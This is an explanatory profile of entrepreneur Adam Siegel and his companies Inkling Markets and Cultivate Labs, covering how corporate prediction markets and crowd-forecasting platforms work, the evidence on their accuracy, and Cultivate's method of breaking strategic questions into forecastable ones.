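# Adam Siegel, Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs

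## Who is Adam Siegel, and how did his two companies come about?

Adam Siegel is a Chicago entrepreneur who has spent about twenty years selling software that combines a group's forecasts into a single probability. In 2006 he co-founded Inkling Markets, which sold prediction-market software to companies. He now runs Cultivate Labs, whose customers have included companies and programmes serving the US and British governments. Academics developed most of the theory of crowd forecasting and ran its best-known experiments. Siegel's career matters because he has had to persuade organisations to try the method and then give their managers a reason to look at the forecasts.

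### Prediction markets and crowd forecasting

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. Usually, as Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* describes, a share pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the event is that a company ships its new product by 1 June, and a share costs 60 cents. An engineer who puts the chance at 75% expects a share to pay 75 cents on average, so she would want to buy. A tester who has just found a serious fault and puts the chance at 40% would rather sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and the price settles where the two balance. People therefore read a price of 60 cents as a probability of roughly 60%, though the price also depends on how much each trader has to spend and is willing to risk.

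Prediction markets don't have to use real money, and Inkling's ran on points with no cash value. For Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015), a reporter tried the public site and made $152.36 in play money by correctly predicting that Joko Widodo would become president of Indonesia. The winnings could only be used for a better place on the site's leaderboard.

Crowd forecasting is the wider practice of collecting many people's probability estimates of an event and combining them into one. A market does this through trading, but people can also simply be asked for their estimates. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security, gives the example of forecasting whether organisers would cancel the 2022 Olympics. One person says 80%, another 65%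 and a third 90%. The consensus forecast is their average, about 78%, and it changes whenever one of them revises their estimate. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) treats markets and polls as two versions of one kind of system and compares their accuracy.

According to ARLIS, organisations now mostly ask for probabilities directly, and prediction markets do well where real money is at stake. Siegel started with markets, when few companies had tried either method.

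### What Siegel saw as a consultant

Siegel studied political science at Indiana University. He learned interface design informally, and described himself to *Washingtonian* as "a hack" at the programming that goes with it. He then spent a decade as a technology consultant at Accenture, where he led a research project on new kinds of user interface, according to his biographical page at Harvard's Belfer Center.

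His clients in those years included banks, telephone companies, car and chip makers, media companies and governments. In *Inkling*, an article for a journal on prediction markets, Siegel (2009) listed what had bothered him about the work. Every company he worked for had office politics. Consultants spent too much time making information look favourable for the people who had hired them. Firms paid millions for collaboration software that hardly anyone used. Useful knowledge sat in isolated pockets, so "the dots were rarely connected."

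He gave the example of a manager at a mid-sized energy company who was installing Windows Vista, then Microsoft's new operating system, for 10,000 people. The project was late and over budget, and the deputies of the three vice-presidents responsible for it were concealing from them how serious the problems were. Going over the deputies' heads would have ended the manager's career there. The manager could otherwise hope for the best, write to the vice-presidents anonymously, or hide the problem by asking for money to hire consultants. Siegel proposed a prediction market because many people could reveal the bad news through the market price without any one of them having to deliver it.

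Siegel wrote that the "a-ha" moment behind the idea came to him and his co-founder from James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*. The book popularised the finding that the combined guess of a varied group often beats the guesses of its members. Surowiecki and others valued prediction markets chiefly for their accuracy. Siegel agreed that better forecasts were a benefit, but argued that it might matter just as much to learn what employees believed would happen, even when they turned out to be completely wrong. He called this an "early warning system". For example, a manager who finds out in March that the staff expect to miss a June deadline can still do something about it.

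The writer was selling software and gave that account three years after he started, so hindsight may have made it neater. But there is earlier evidence for it in a blog post about a conference on prediction markets at Yahoo, where Inkling Markets (2006) made the same case. The post described an example from a Microsoft speaker, in which a market showed that everyone expected a project to run late, and the team then cut features and met the deadline.

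The diagnosis also has support from outside the company. Koleman Strumpf, an economist at the University of Kansas, explained the reasoning in his introduction to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009), the special issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets in which Siegel's article appeared. Executives cannot read everything, so middle managers decide what reaches them. Those managers have a motive to hold back whatever reflects badly on them, and their subordinates have little to gain by contradicting the boss. Anonymous trading offers a way around this problem. In his commentary on Siegel's article, Paul Rhode wrote that the same filtering saves executives a great deal of time, and that managers who see a market as a threat to their control of information will fight it. Siegel also expected resistance, and predicted that the strongest would come from people who had benefited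 from office politics.

Siegel's emphasis on early warning makes his work harder to judge. If a wrong forecast can also count as a success, accuracy is only part of the evidence. Forecasts can be compared with what happened, but it is much harder to show that a market helped a manager understand the company better, and harder still to show that the manager acted differently as a result.

### Y Combinator and the first product

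The company began with Nathan Kontny, a programmer who had also worked as a consultant at Accenture. In 2005 Kontny, then at the e-commerce firm Digital River, approached Siegel about starting a business together. He later told Justin Jackson, host of the podcast *Product People*, that he had wanted software for gathering the wisdom of his friends, and that the two founders discovered very quickly how useful it was to large companies.

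Siegel and Kontny applied to Y Combinator, an investor that funds start-ups in groups and was then choosing its second group. Siegel described the interview in *Inkling's final chapter* (2015), his farewell post on the Inkling Markets blog. They travelled to Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a twenty-minute meeting. As he remembered it, they talked mostly about Kontny's skill as a programmer and the logo of Siegel's political blog, and hardly discussed the business idea. The two spent the rest of the day wandering around Harvard, wondering whether they were making a mistake. Y Combinator then phoned to offer an investment of $18,000, which they had a few minutes to accept, and they did. The next day they went home to Chicago and resigned from their jobs. Two months later they were living in a rented house in Cupertino, California, writing the software.

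According to a page on its own site, Inkling Markets was one of only eight start-ups in the winter 2006 batch. Siegel says the company was accepted because of its founders, so its acceptance is poor evidence that experienced investors had examined prediction markets and liked what they saw.

The pair worked seven days a week from January. By December 2006, according to the blog, they had a working product, a way for customers to set up their own markets, and an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell so that no trader has to wait for another. Customers ranged from very large corporations to a one-person start-up, and several academics were running experiments on the software. The founders had also begun spending their weekends on a second product, Worthio. Inkling argued on the blog that month that prediction-market software should be as common in companies as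 email, and that every employee should be a trader.

The Belfer Center's biography overstates Inkling's originality in crediting it with having "introduced the internal use of prediction markets to companies". Strumpf, writing in 2009, dated the first known corporate markets to about ten years earlier, and the speakers at the Yahoo conference in 2006 included people from Google, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft who were there to describe how their own employers used them. Inkling offered a ready-made product to firms that did not want to build one. In March 2008, Inkling Markets' press release *Inkling Introduces Self-Service Prediction Market Platform* (2008) announced four pay-as-you-go plans for small businesses and single departments. Siegel, as chief executive, said a pilot had shown strong demand from smaller groups that wanted to avoid the trouble of buying corporate software.

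Washingtonian lists Chevron, Ford, Lockheed Martin, the Defense Department and unnamed intelligence agencies among Inkling's customers. The company still consisted of only Siegel and Kontny when CNN opened an Inkling market on the 2008 elections to its audience.

### Cityposh, and Kontny's departure

In February 2011 the founders announced another venture. Inkling Markets' *Cityposh our second company* (2011) described a website for "penny auctions", starting in Chicago. Users bought bids at 50 cents each. Every bid raised the item's price by one cent and put the bidder in first place, and whoever was in first place when time ran out could buy the item at that price. The winner might get a restaurant voucher for less than a dollar plus the cost of the bids. The business made its money from the bids, mostly those placed by people who didn't win. An item that sold for $1 had drawn about a hundred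 bids, worth $50 if the bidders had paid for every one.

The announcement promised that Inkling would not suffer and described Cityposh as another of the founders' quick experiments. *From Six Figure Corporate Salary To $0 And A Co-Founder*, Techli's introduction to an April 2011 interview with Siegel, presented him as co-founder of Inkling and recent founder of Cityposh. But Inkling did change, because Kontny left to work on Cityposh. He told Jackson that Inkling had become mature software for large companies and had "gotten away from something I can really relate to". He wanted to make things he would use himself. Siegel, who had been interested in large companies from the start, kept Inkling going with a small staff.

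Kontny took Cityposh through Y Combinator in 2011, and it became a maker of branded games in which players matched pictures of a clothing chain's sweaters or a television network's actors. People played for about two hours a day on average. But when a contest ended, clients could not tell whether it had brought them any sales or viewers, and few came back for a second contest. Kontny called the project a failure and blamed himself for starting with a clever piece of technology instead of a customer's problem.

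### From Inkling to Cultivate Labs

Siegel ran Inkling without his first partner for four more years. On 2 September 2015 he announced that he and Ben Roesch had founded a new company, which would trade as Cultivate Labs, and that it had acquired Inkling and all its assets. Y Combinator, an investor in Inkling, lists the start-up as "Acquired" in its directory entry, *Inkling*. The buyer was a company that Inkling's own chief executive had just set up, not an outsider as the word usually suggests, so the label is not evidence of Inkling's market value.

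Along with the new name, Siegel promised an entirely rebuilt forecasting platform over the following months, and a separate product that would let employees rank new ideas through a form of crowdfunding. The mission he announced was to improve the way organisations work by drawing on what their people know, and it did not mention prediction markets. He also thanked clients from the first ten years, writing that prediction markets had been new to every company Inkling worked with and that someone inside had always had to take a risk on them, "whether the project ultimately succeeded or failed".

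The Belfer Center's biography dates the founding of Cultivate Labs to 2014. Two commercial databases, LeadIQ's *Cultivate Labs, Inc Employee Directory* and Craft's *Cultivate Labs*, date it to 2015, which fits the public announcement. Both could be right, since the founders may have set up a firm in 2014 and relaunched it as Cultivate Labs the next year. Siegel wrote in his post that he had formed the new company but didn't say when, and Craft lists a second name for it, Flyoverworks. September 2015 is the safe date for the acquisition and the public launch.

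Siegel is still chief executive of Cultivate. The Belfer Center's biography lists national-security agencies in the United States and Europe among the users of the company's software and services, along with drug companies, investment banks and large research institutions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* also names him as chief executive, and credits a public forecasting site run by one of Cultivate's partners, a Georgetown University think tank, with helping to develop the company's method of breaking big questions into small ones. One of his two articles on *Adam Siegel*, his author page at Entrepreneur magazine, returns to his old complaint and discusses preventing office politics in a start-up.

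The company remains small. LeadIQ put its staff at about eight in April 2026, Inkling's website once listed twelve, and Y Combinator's entry lists eleven. These counts are rough, and a software firm can serve many customers with few people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, called 2026 the year prediction markets went "from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion dollar ...", but he was referring to exchanges such as Kalshi, where people trade for real money. Forecasting among a company's own staff, the business Siegel chose in 2006, is still far less common than email.

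## How did Inkling's markets work, and what did Siegel learn from them?

Inkling's automated market maker set its prices using a rule devised by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The company adopted the rule in 2006.

### The automated market maker

Hanson began with scoring rules, which are formulas that reward forecasters in such a way that they do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, set out the arithmetic they had used to turn his idea into working markets at Microsoft. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, described an equivalent method in which the program keeps track of a single quantity, the cost function. For an event with two outcomes, "yes" and "no", it is:

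C = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

Here x is the number of "yes" shares sold so far, y is the number of "no" shares sold, and b is a number the organiser chooses. A trader pays whatever the purchase adds to C. The current price of a "yes" share is e^(x/b) divided by (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)), so the "yes" and "no" prices always add to 1.

Suppose b is 100, a winning share pays 1 and nobody has traded yet. Both prices are 0.50, and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.315. An engineer buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to 97.408, so she pays about 28.09, or 0.56 a share, and the price goes up to about 0.62. Another 50 shares would cost her 33.92 and take the price to 0.73. If she thinks the chance is 62%, she should stop after the first 50, because the next share would cost more than she expects it to pay. A colleague who thinks 62% is too high can buy "no" shares and push the price back down. (These settings are illustrative,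 not Inkling's.)

The value of b determines how far each trade moves the price. With b at 1,000, the same 50 shares would cost 25.31 and lift the price only to about 0.51. It also limits how much the program can lose. In a market that opens at even odds, that limit is b ln 2, or about 69 when b is 100. Berg and Proebsting found choosing b "vexing". If b is too low, prices swing wildly with every trade, and if it is too high, a small group cannot move them far enough to express its opinion.

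Inkling quoted prices out of $100, so a price of $62 meant a 62% chance. Some of its markets had many possible answers. *Better Pricing for Tournament Prediction Markets*, a post on the prediction-market group blog Midas Oracle, described one on a 65-team basketball tournament. If a purchase raised one team's price by $5, the other 64 prices fell by $5 in total, with the favourites falling most. The post pointed out that this ignored the draw, which determines which teams can meet.

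Siegel wrote that the market maker let him offer a trading page simple enough for employees at every level. Strumpf, who ran a market on Inkling for business students at Kansas, agreed. In Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets in the Classroom*, he reported that 475 traders had made over 27,000 trades in 139 markets within three and a half months. His one reservation was that students using such a simple page would not learn how a real exchange matches buyers with sellers.

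### Two election markets

Inkling ran its largest market for CNN, on the 2008 American elections. According to Siegel's 2009 article in The Journal of Prediction Markets, more than 55,000 people made close to 3 million trades in nine months, or roughly fifty each.

The market started badly. CNN put it on its front page on the afternoon of 8 January 2008, the day of the New Hampshire Democratic primary. The closing prices were $82.60 for Barack Obama and $16.40 for Hillary Clinton, but Clinton won. Inkling Markets answered critics in *Misinterpreting results from prediction markets* (2008), pointing out that an event with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six. That is a fair defence, but it also means that one correct forecast would have proved just as little about the market's accuracy.

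Traders posted more practical complaints under Inkling Markets' *CNN Political Market Launches* (2008). CNN had moved the deadline in a question about an endorsement by John Edwards from 1 March to 1 June, after people had bought shares. It had also closed a question about when Clinton would drop out, although she had only suspended her campaign. Some traders waited more than a week for their winnings. Siegel had already listed five reasons why markets fail in a talk at the Yahoo conference in December 2006, as Inkling Markets recorded: confusing descriptions "with lots of loopholes", biased questions, outcomes that nobody could verify, unrealistic timeframes and a lack of information for traders to go on.

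Siegel learned about cheating from markets on Chicago's 2007 elections. A local government worker had used Inkling to set up markets on the alderman races in all fifty wards. After the local press took notice, supporters began opening several accounts each, known as "sock puppets", and using them to push up their candidates' prices. This was easy because anyone with another email address could open another account for free, and the market maker would always sell to it.

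Siegel learned to look for several accounts that steadily lost money while one account in the same market rose sharply, then check whether they shared an IP address. Inkling later built monitoring tools for its customers.

Research on real-money markets is more reassuring about manipulation. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined attempts to move prices in American election markets since the 1880s. Prices usually shifted at first and soon returned close to where they had been. But manipulators in those markets risked real money, while the owner of a sock puppet on Inkling had nothing to lose. Other bettors in the election markets could also profit from correcting the price.

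Inkling Markets' *Chicago Politics* (2007) predicted that a manager would one day run a secret campaign to persuade traders that a project wouldn't be late. Two years later, Siegel had not heard of any collusion inside a company. He also wrote that collusion would be extremely difficult to detect, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it wasn't happening.

### Were the prices calibrated?

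The New Hampshire argument led Inkling to examine its markets in bulk. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Inkling Markets' *Judging a prediction market's accuracy* (2008), published that June, included a first calibration graph, made using a method that Google had applied to its own internal markets. For the 2009 article, Siegel repeated the check on over 7,000 markets, comparing the final price of each answer with how often answers at that price turned out to be right. The two matched closely, though less so for prices between $40 and $50. Siegel suggested that this might be because traders regard anything near 50% as a toss-up.

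Siegel was a vendor assessing his own product, and his method was generous to it. In a comment on the 2008 post, David Pennock, a researcher at Yahoo, had asked when Inkling recorded the prices and said he would like to see how accuracy changed over time. In his article, Siegel says only that the prices came from the end of each market, when much of the uncertainty may have been resolved. For example, a price on 30 May might be right about a 1 June launch because everyone in the building can see whether the product is ready, but the manager would have needed that forecast in March.

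Calibration is also a limited test. If 30% of a company's projects finish on time, a market that gives every project a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the company decide which ones to rescue. Siegel's graph suggests that Inkling's markets did better, since they separated likely answers from unlikely ones. But he pooled markets from across the platform and did not compare their prices with the forecasts his customers already had, so a company could not tell from the graph whether a market would forecast better than its own planners.

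### Play money against real money

Everyone on Inkling traded with play money, and many economists doubted that people would forecast carefully with nothing at stake. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues tested this in *Prediction Markets* (2004), using 208 American football games. For each game they took the last price before noon from TradeSports, where people bet real money, and from NewsFutures, a play-money site that Emile Servan-Schreiber ran. The favourites won 65.9% of their games on TradeSports and 66.8% on NewsFutures. The prices implied that the losing team had, on average, a 43.9% chance of winning on TradeSports and 43.6% on NewsFutures. Neither difference was statistically significant.

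The researchers suspected that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information. But it also gives more influence to anyone who happens to be rich, whereas a trader can build up play money only by forecasting well. (Sock puppets undermine this advantage.)

Football is a favourable case for play money because so much is publicly known about the teams. In *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events outside sport, which are closer to what Inkling's customers wanted to forecast.

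Servan-Schreiber returned to the argument in July 2026, when billions of dollars were passing through the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. In a newspaper column, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, he rejected the claim that markets work only because traders risk real money. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) gives the supporting figures and covers 1,141 markets over twelve years on Hypermind, his present play-money site. He used the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Hypermind scored 0.119. After he adjusted for the mix of topics, Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151. The exchanges' markets covered different questions at different times, so he claimed only that the three were in the same range. He too is a vendor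 testing his own product, and Hypermind has paid its best traders €72,000 in prizes over the years, so its traders have something to gain.

Studies disagree on whether larger stakes make prediction markets more accurate. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, argue that election markets owe their accuracy to financial incentives. In the 2024 presidential race, four markets without a cap on stakes had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better), while PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Those scores all depend on one result, Donald Trump's victory, so they favour whichever market rated his chances highest. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that Clinton and Huang analysed more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle and found PredictIt more accurate than both Kalshi and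 Polymarket.

This evidence shows that play money can produce useful forecasts when enough people care about the game, though not that it is always as good as real money. The first point was the one that mattered for Inkling, because a company can hardly require its staff to bet their own money on its sales figures.

### Getting employees to trade

Siegel reported that 65–75% of the employees invited to a company's marketplace typically signed up. A small share of them became fanatical users, a large share made a few trades a month, and the rest stopped after one or two trades. He thought a market needed at least 15 to 20 traders for its price to mean much, so a company with 100 participants would be unwise to open 20 markets at once.

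Siegel also told customers to expect one or two people to spend 8–12 hours a week on the markets for the first three months, and 2–4 hours a week after that, writing questions, sending out news about the results and analysing the trading. He recommended keeping markets short, because traders who have to wait a year for a result may never come back. One large client set its marketing department against its sales team and rewarded whichever had the higher average winnings each quarter.

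Siegel did not think cash was necessary. If a company insisted on prizes, he advised against giving one to the top trader, who usually gets so far ahead that everyone else loses interest. He preferred a lottery in which traders with more play money have a better chance of winning. Rewarding only first place can also distort prices, because a trader who is far behind might as well bet everything on a long shot.

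Luckner and Weinhardt report some contrary evidence in *How to Pay Traders in Information Markets*. In a market on the 2006 football World Cup, they paid one group of traders a fixed sum, another according to rank and a third in proportion to their play money. The group paid by rank produced the most accurate prices. The study did not test a lottery, though one with odds in proportion to play money would be closest to the proportional payments. Siegel also had a different goal, which was to get busy employees to keep trading for months.

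Inkling offered free pilots, and Siegel saw many that went no further. He put the failures down to three causes:

- Senior managers were afraid of what a market might reveal and stopped it before it could prove its value.
- People asked the wrong questions. "Should we invest in x technology?" has no outcome that anyone can check, and other questions had answers that were of no use to the business.
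- Too few people took part. Companies often wanted to try a market with five to seven friends.

He also gave four reasons why pilots succeed: senior management supports them, a respected employee advocates for them, people ask provocative and meaningful questions early and often, and the results become part of everyday conversation at the company. The last is closer to a description of success than a cause of it. Siegel described his reasons for failure as hypotheses, and he did not say how many pilots had failed or succeeded.

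### Is it enough to know what employees believe?

Siegel argued that exposing employees' beliefs may matter as much as accuracy, so he could defend the markets even when a forecast missed. After New Hampshire his company went further and called insight into what people are thinking "the most important role of prediction markets". In a comment that Midas Oracle reproduced, he pointed out that an employee who opens a market on a risk nobody had considered has already told management something new, so he urged customers to let anyone ask a question. Bo Cowgill, who created Google's internal market and sat on Inkling's advisory board, also thought vendors should sell more than forecasts, because it was unclear how much companies cared about accuracy.

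Crane and Strumpf point out that the most active traders largely set a market's price, so it is not an average of what the participants believe. On Kalshi, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. If a few fanatical users dominate a company's market in the same way, the price could be an excellent forecast but a poor guide to what most of the staff think. A manager who wants to know that might do better with an anonymous survey.

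Rhode, who expected managers to guard their monopoly on information, also asked in his commentary who would choose a market's questions. Senior managers would welcome a market on product demand or on whether a team will meet its deadline, but they would be much less pleased with one on when layoffs will begin or how soon the company president will be fired. Siegel's experience supports Rhode's point. Siegel admitted that the companies with the most office politics, which arguably needed markets most, were also the hardest to sell them to.

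Twelve years later, three forecasters from a group called Samotsvety reviewed companies' experience with prediction markets for Upstart, a lending company that was considering using them. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) advised against company-internal markets except for limited uses. They acknowledged that such markets could be accurate, citing research at three firms where market forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than expert forecasts. But they were struck by how many well-known companies had tried markets and then dropped them. Google's first market, for example, ended after its main advocates left. They were much surer of this pattern than of its causes, but they suspected clumsy software, the difficulty of writing useful questions and the social disruption that markets cause.

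They also questioned whether the early warning was useful. A forecast that a project will be late may change nothing, because managers would have acted the same way without it. The market also takes up staff time, which costs money. By their estimate, 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour might each spend one to four hours on a market, for a total of $1,000 to $40,000 per question. The reviewers sold forecasting services and listed their own group among the alternatives, so they had an interest in the comparison. Even so, their standard is the right one for Siegel's claim, because learning what employees believe is worth paying for only if somebody then acts differently.

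His article's evidence on that point is mostly what customers told him. Cisco said that a group's view gave the business "a sense of what is likely". A consumer-products company had needed a year to overcome resistance from its managers. It said it was too early to measure the value, although its commercial and technical staff had begun to learn about each other's work. It said its next challenge was to ask questions whose answers would be useful to decision-makers.

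## What does Cultivate Labs offer, and how does Siegel think forecasts become useful?

At Cultivate Labs, Siegel usually has clients' employees state a probability rather than trade shares, as Inkling had them do. He also added a method for finding questions that bear on a client's decision. The main product is Cultivate Forecasts. A second, Ignite, lets employees propose projects and fund one another's ideas. According to Cuspera, a directory of business software, 400 people in one AstraZeneca department used Ignite in yearly campaigns.

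### From a question to a consensus forecast

Someone first has to write a question whose answer anyone can check on a set date, which is harder than it looks. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of asking who will control the US Senate after an election. The writer might define control as holding more than half the seats. But the vice-president breaks ties, independents can side with a party, and a rebellious senator can block their own party's plans. The strict definition gives the question a clear answer, but that answer may not tell the client quite what they wanted to know.

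Each participant then enters a probability, usually with written reasons, and can change it whenever new information comes in. Colleagues cannot see who made which forecast. The software combines the latest forecasts into a consensus and scores everyone once the answer is known.

In the ARLIS example about the 2022 Olympics, three people put the chance of a cancellation at 80%, 65% and 90%, giving a consensus of about 78%. If the second person reads about a new outbreak and raises their forecast to 80%, the consensus rises to 83.3%.

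The Games went ahead, so all three were on the wrong side. One common version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The original forecasts score 1.28, 0.85 and 1.62, an average of 1.25, while the consensus scores 1.23. If the organisers had cancelled, the consensus would have beaten the forecasters' average score by the same 0.02. With squared errors, the average of several forecasts always scores at least as well as those forecasts do on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree.

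The combined forecast need not beat the best individual forecast, and here the person who said 65% did much better. SourceForge's *Cultivate Forecasts*, a directory entry describing the product, promises a consensus "often more accurate than any single expert". That is plausible mainly because a client seldom knows beforehand which expert to trust.

The individual forecasts are also useful because when everyone states a probability, a manager can compare groups, which a single market price doesn't allow. If the engineers think there's a 40% chance of meeting a launch date and the sales team thinks there's an 80% chance, the manager knows whom to talk to and can use their written reasons to decide what to ask. ARLIS reports that many recipients find these reasons among the most useful things they receive.

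### Does giving up the market cost accuracy?

Siegel moved away from markets gradually. An early reviewer for HackerNoon tried Cultivate's AlphaCast, in which users entered a probability, and thought it was a basic polling tool until Siegel pointed out that it ran on a market. An automated market maker can work this way by buying or selling shares on the user's behalf until the price matches the user's estimate.

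Cultivate dropped internal markets after fifteen years, according to the futurist Dawson's *Prediction markets and crowdsourced futures*, updated in July 2026, though SourceForge still lists both markets and direct estimates among the product's methods. Dawson reports that the company had decided that good questions and people's interest in answering them matter more than how people enter their forecasts. It also thought that trading scared off some employees and gave others a chance to distort the price. Yagudin and colleagues add that a market requires constant attention because profits and losses are immediate, whereas people who state probabilities can update them occasionally without noticeably worse results.

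The two methods also combine opinions differently. If the three Olympics forecasters trade in turn, and each has enough play money to move the price to their own estimate, the price ends at the last trader's estimate, 90%. The effect is usually weaker in practice, because real traders have limited funds and may learn from the price. Still, someone who disagrees with the market may have to keep trading for their opinion to count, while in a poll one forecast is enough.

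Early research suggested that simply averaging people's forecasts would be less accurate than using a market. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 events in a geopolitical tournament. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polled forecasts. The polls outperformed the markets only when the researchers combined the forecasts in a different way.

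*Crowd Prediction Systems* describes the improved recipe. It drops older forecasts, gives more weight to people with good records, and pushes the result away from 50%. The last step uses this formula, in which p is the average and a is a number fitted to past results:

adjusted forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

When a is 1.5, the value for ordinary teams, a consensus of 78% becomes 87%. The reasoning is that each person is cautious because they hold only part of the evidence, so the average is more cautious than the combined evidence justifies. In those teams, the most accurate forecaster also had about sixteen times as much weight as the middling one.

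The same study tested Siegel's software. Its data come from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. The project ran markets on Inkling's platform in the last two seasons. Drawing on Inkling's experience, the researchers set b, which controls how far each trade moves the price, at 250. Buying 100 "yes" shares then moved an even-odds price from $50 to $59.87.

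In the third season, with 147 questions, the Inkling market was more accurate than a conventional one in which traders had to find each other, especially on questions that drew few traders. In the fourth, the researchers compared Inkling markets with polls on 136 questions. They ran both with ordinary forecasters and with "superforecasters", people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. These are the average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

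| Forecasters | Inkling market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The polls did slightly better in both rows, but by too little to rule out chance. That supports Cultivate's view that the mechanism matters less than people once thought. The comparison doesn't isolate the mechanism, though, because poll members could share information in teams while traders worked alone. The participants were also unlike a company's staff. All had degrees, most had completed about three hours of tests and training, and active ones received a $250 gift certificate.

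Choosing the right people made far more difference. The superforecaster crowds were less than a third the size of the ordinary ones, yet their error was about 21% lower. A plain average of their forecasts beat the full method applied to the ordinary teams. The researchers concluded that managers should find and rely on small, select crowds.

This advice is in tension with Siegel's wish to hear from the whole workforce. Siegel and Warren Hatch were the guests on the Bertelsmann Foundation's *Intro to crowdsourced forecasting*, the first episode of a podcast on transatlantic relations. Hatch is chief executive of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. His firm sells forecasts by superforecasters, while Siegel's sells a way to collect forecasts from a crowd the client chooses. The research supports Hatch's approach for estimating the probability that a foreign government will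 fall. But a company that wants to know whether its own software will ship on time needs to ask the people building it, even if their forecasting records are mediocre.

### What managers have to do

Siegel advised managers in an article for Hart Energy, an oil and gas publisher, based on a pilot at an unnamed multinational. He wanted executives to support the project visibly and respond to what they learned, employees to take part anonymously, and questions to bear directly on important decisions. Most importantly, he called for a "new decision life cycle", in which managers collect forecasts and then explain why they accepted or rejected them.

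That last requirement addresses the weakness of Inkling's early warnings, which were valuable only if somebody acted on them. A manager who must explain why they ignored a 30% forecast has to at least read it. ARLIS similarly advises telling participants at the start who will receive the forecasts and how those people will use them. It also describes "Learning Labs", where an expert gives a talk and takes questions before the group makes and discusses forecasts.

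Siegel suggested promising employees anonymity, which would protect someone whose forecast embarrasses the boss. He also proposed telling employees that the initiative was important enough to be a primary performance indicator. That would weaken the promise of anonymity, because somebody would have to know who took part and perhaps how well they did.

Siegel wrote that the oil company was judging drilling sites more accurately, anticipating competitors better and benefiting financially. He gave no figures and no comparison with how the company had forecast before.

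Shell's exploration group started using Cultivate's platform with 200 employees in the Gulf of Mexico and later expanded the programme to more than 800 around the world. In its summary of the work, Cuspera credits insights from the platform with "a 94% success rate in a recent lease sale", but doesn't explain what the 94% measures.

In an American offshore lease sale, companies submit sealed bids for the right to explore blocks of seabed, and the highest bid normally wins the block. The figure could mean that Shell won 94% of the blocks it bid for. Shell could have raised that rate by bidding more, and an exploration group that wins nearly every block may be overpaying. The figure could also mean that 94% of the employees' forecasts about the sale came true. That would depend on how hard the questions were, since it is easy to predict who will win a block that only one company wants. Neither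 result would show that Shell found oil.

Cuspera also gives no comparison, such as Shell's results in earlier sales or its usual planners' forecasts for the same blocks, so the 94% is very weak evidence that the crowd forecast well. The summary's other claim is that forecasts influenced the size of bids and reduced over-optimism. This is more interesting, because it would mean that somebody at Shell acted on the forecasts, but the summary is a directory's retelling of a vendor's success story and doesn't identify any bid that changed. Cuspera's account of Broadspectrum, an Australian contractor where several hundred employees made forecasts, also claims better accuracy without giving a number.

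### Breaking a big question into small ones

Executives and officials often care about questions that nobody can forecast directly, such as whether the United States will regain its lead in semiconductors. That question has no deadline, and people could argue for years about the answer. Cultivate uses issue decomposition to connect such a question to ones that a crowd can forecast.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative traces the method to two older ways of preparing for the future. In scenario planning, people imagine several futures and work out what they would do in each. This helps them think through a complicated problem, but they cannot prepare for every scenario. Probabilistic forecasting estimates how likely an event is, but becomes less accurate the further ahead people look. In a Foreign Affairs article, *A Better Crystal Ball*, Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed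 combining the two through "clusters of questions" that give early signs of which future is coming. Foretell, Georgetown's public forecasting site, began applying the proposal. Cultivate developed its method from that work and from techniques that American intelligence analysts already used.

Cultivate applied the method to semiconductors for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The entries below are an illustration, not the White House's own map.

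| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic question | The broad issue | Will the US regain its lead in semiconductors? |
| Driver | Something that directly influences the issue | Manufacturing capacity in the US |
| Sub-driver | A narrower part of a driver | Construction of advanced chip factories |
| Signal | An event or figure that shows where the driver is heading | The number of advanced factories in production |
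| Forecast question | The signal with a threshold and a date | Will at least three new advanced factories start commercial production by 31 December 2028? |

A full map would have several drivers, each with its own signals. The drivers might include the supply of engineers and the progress of foreign rivals. According to Cuspera, the White House project took a year. Cultivate held workshops, did research with experts, drew the map and wrote questions for INFER, Foretell's successor. Quarterly reports then showed how likely each scenario looked and how the experts' judgement had changed.

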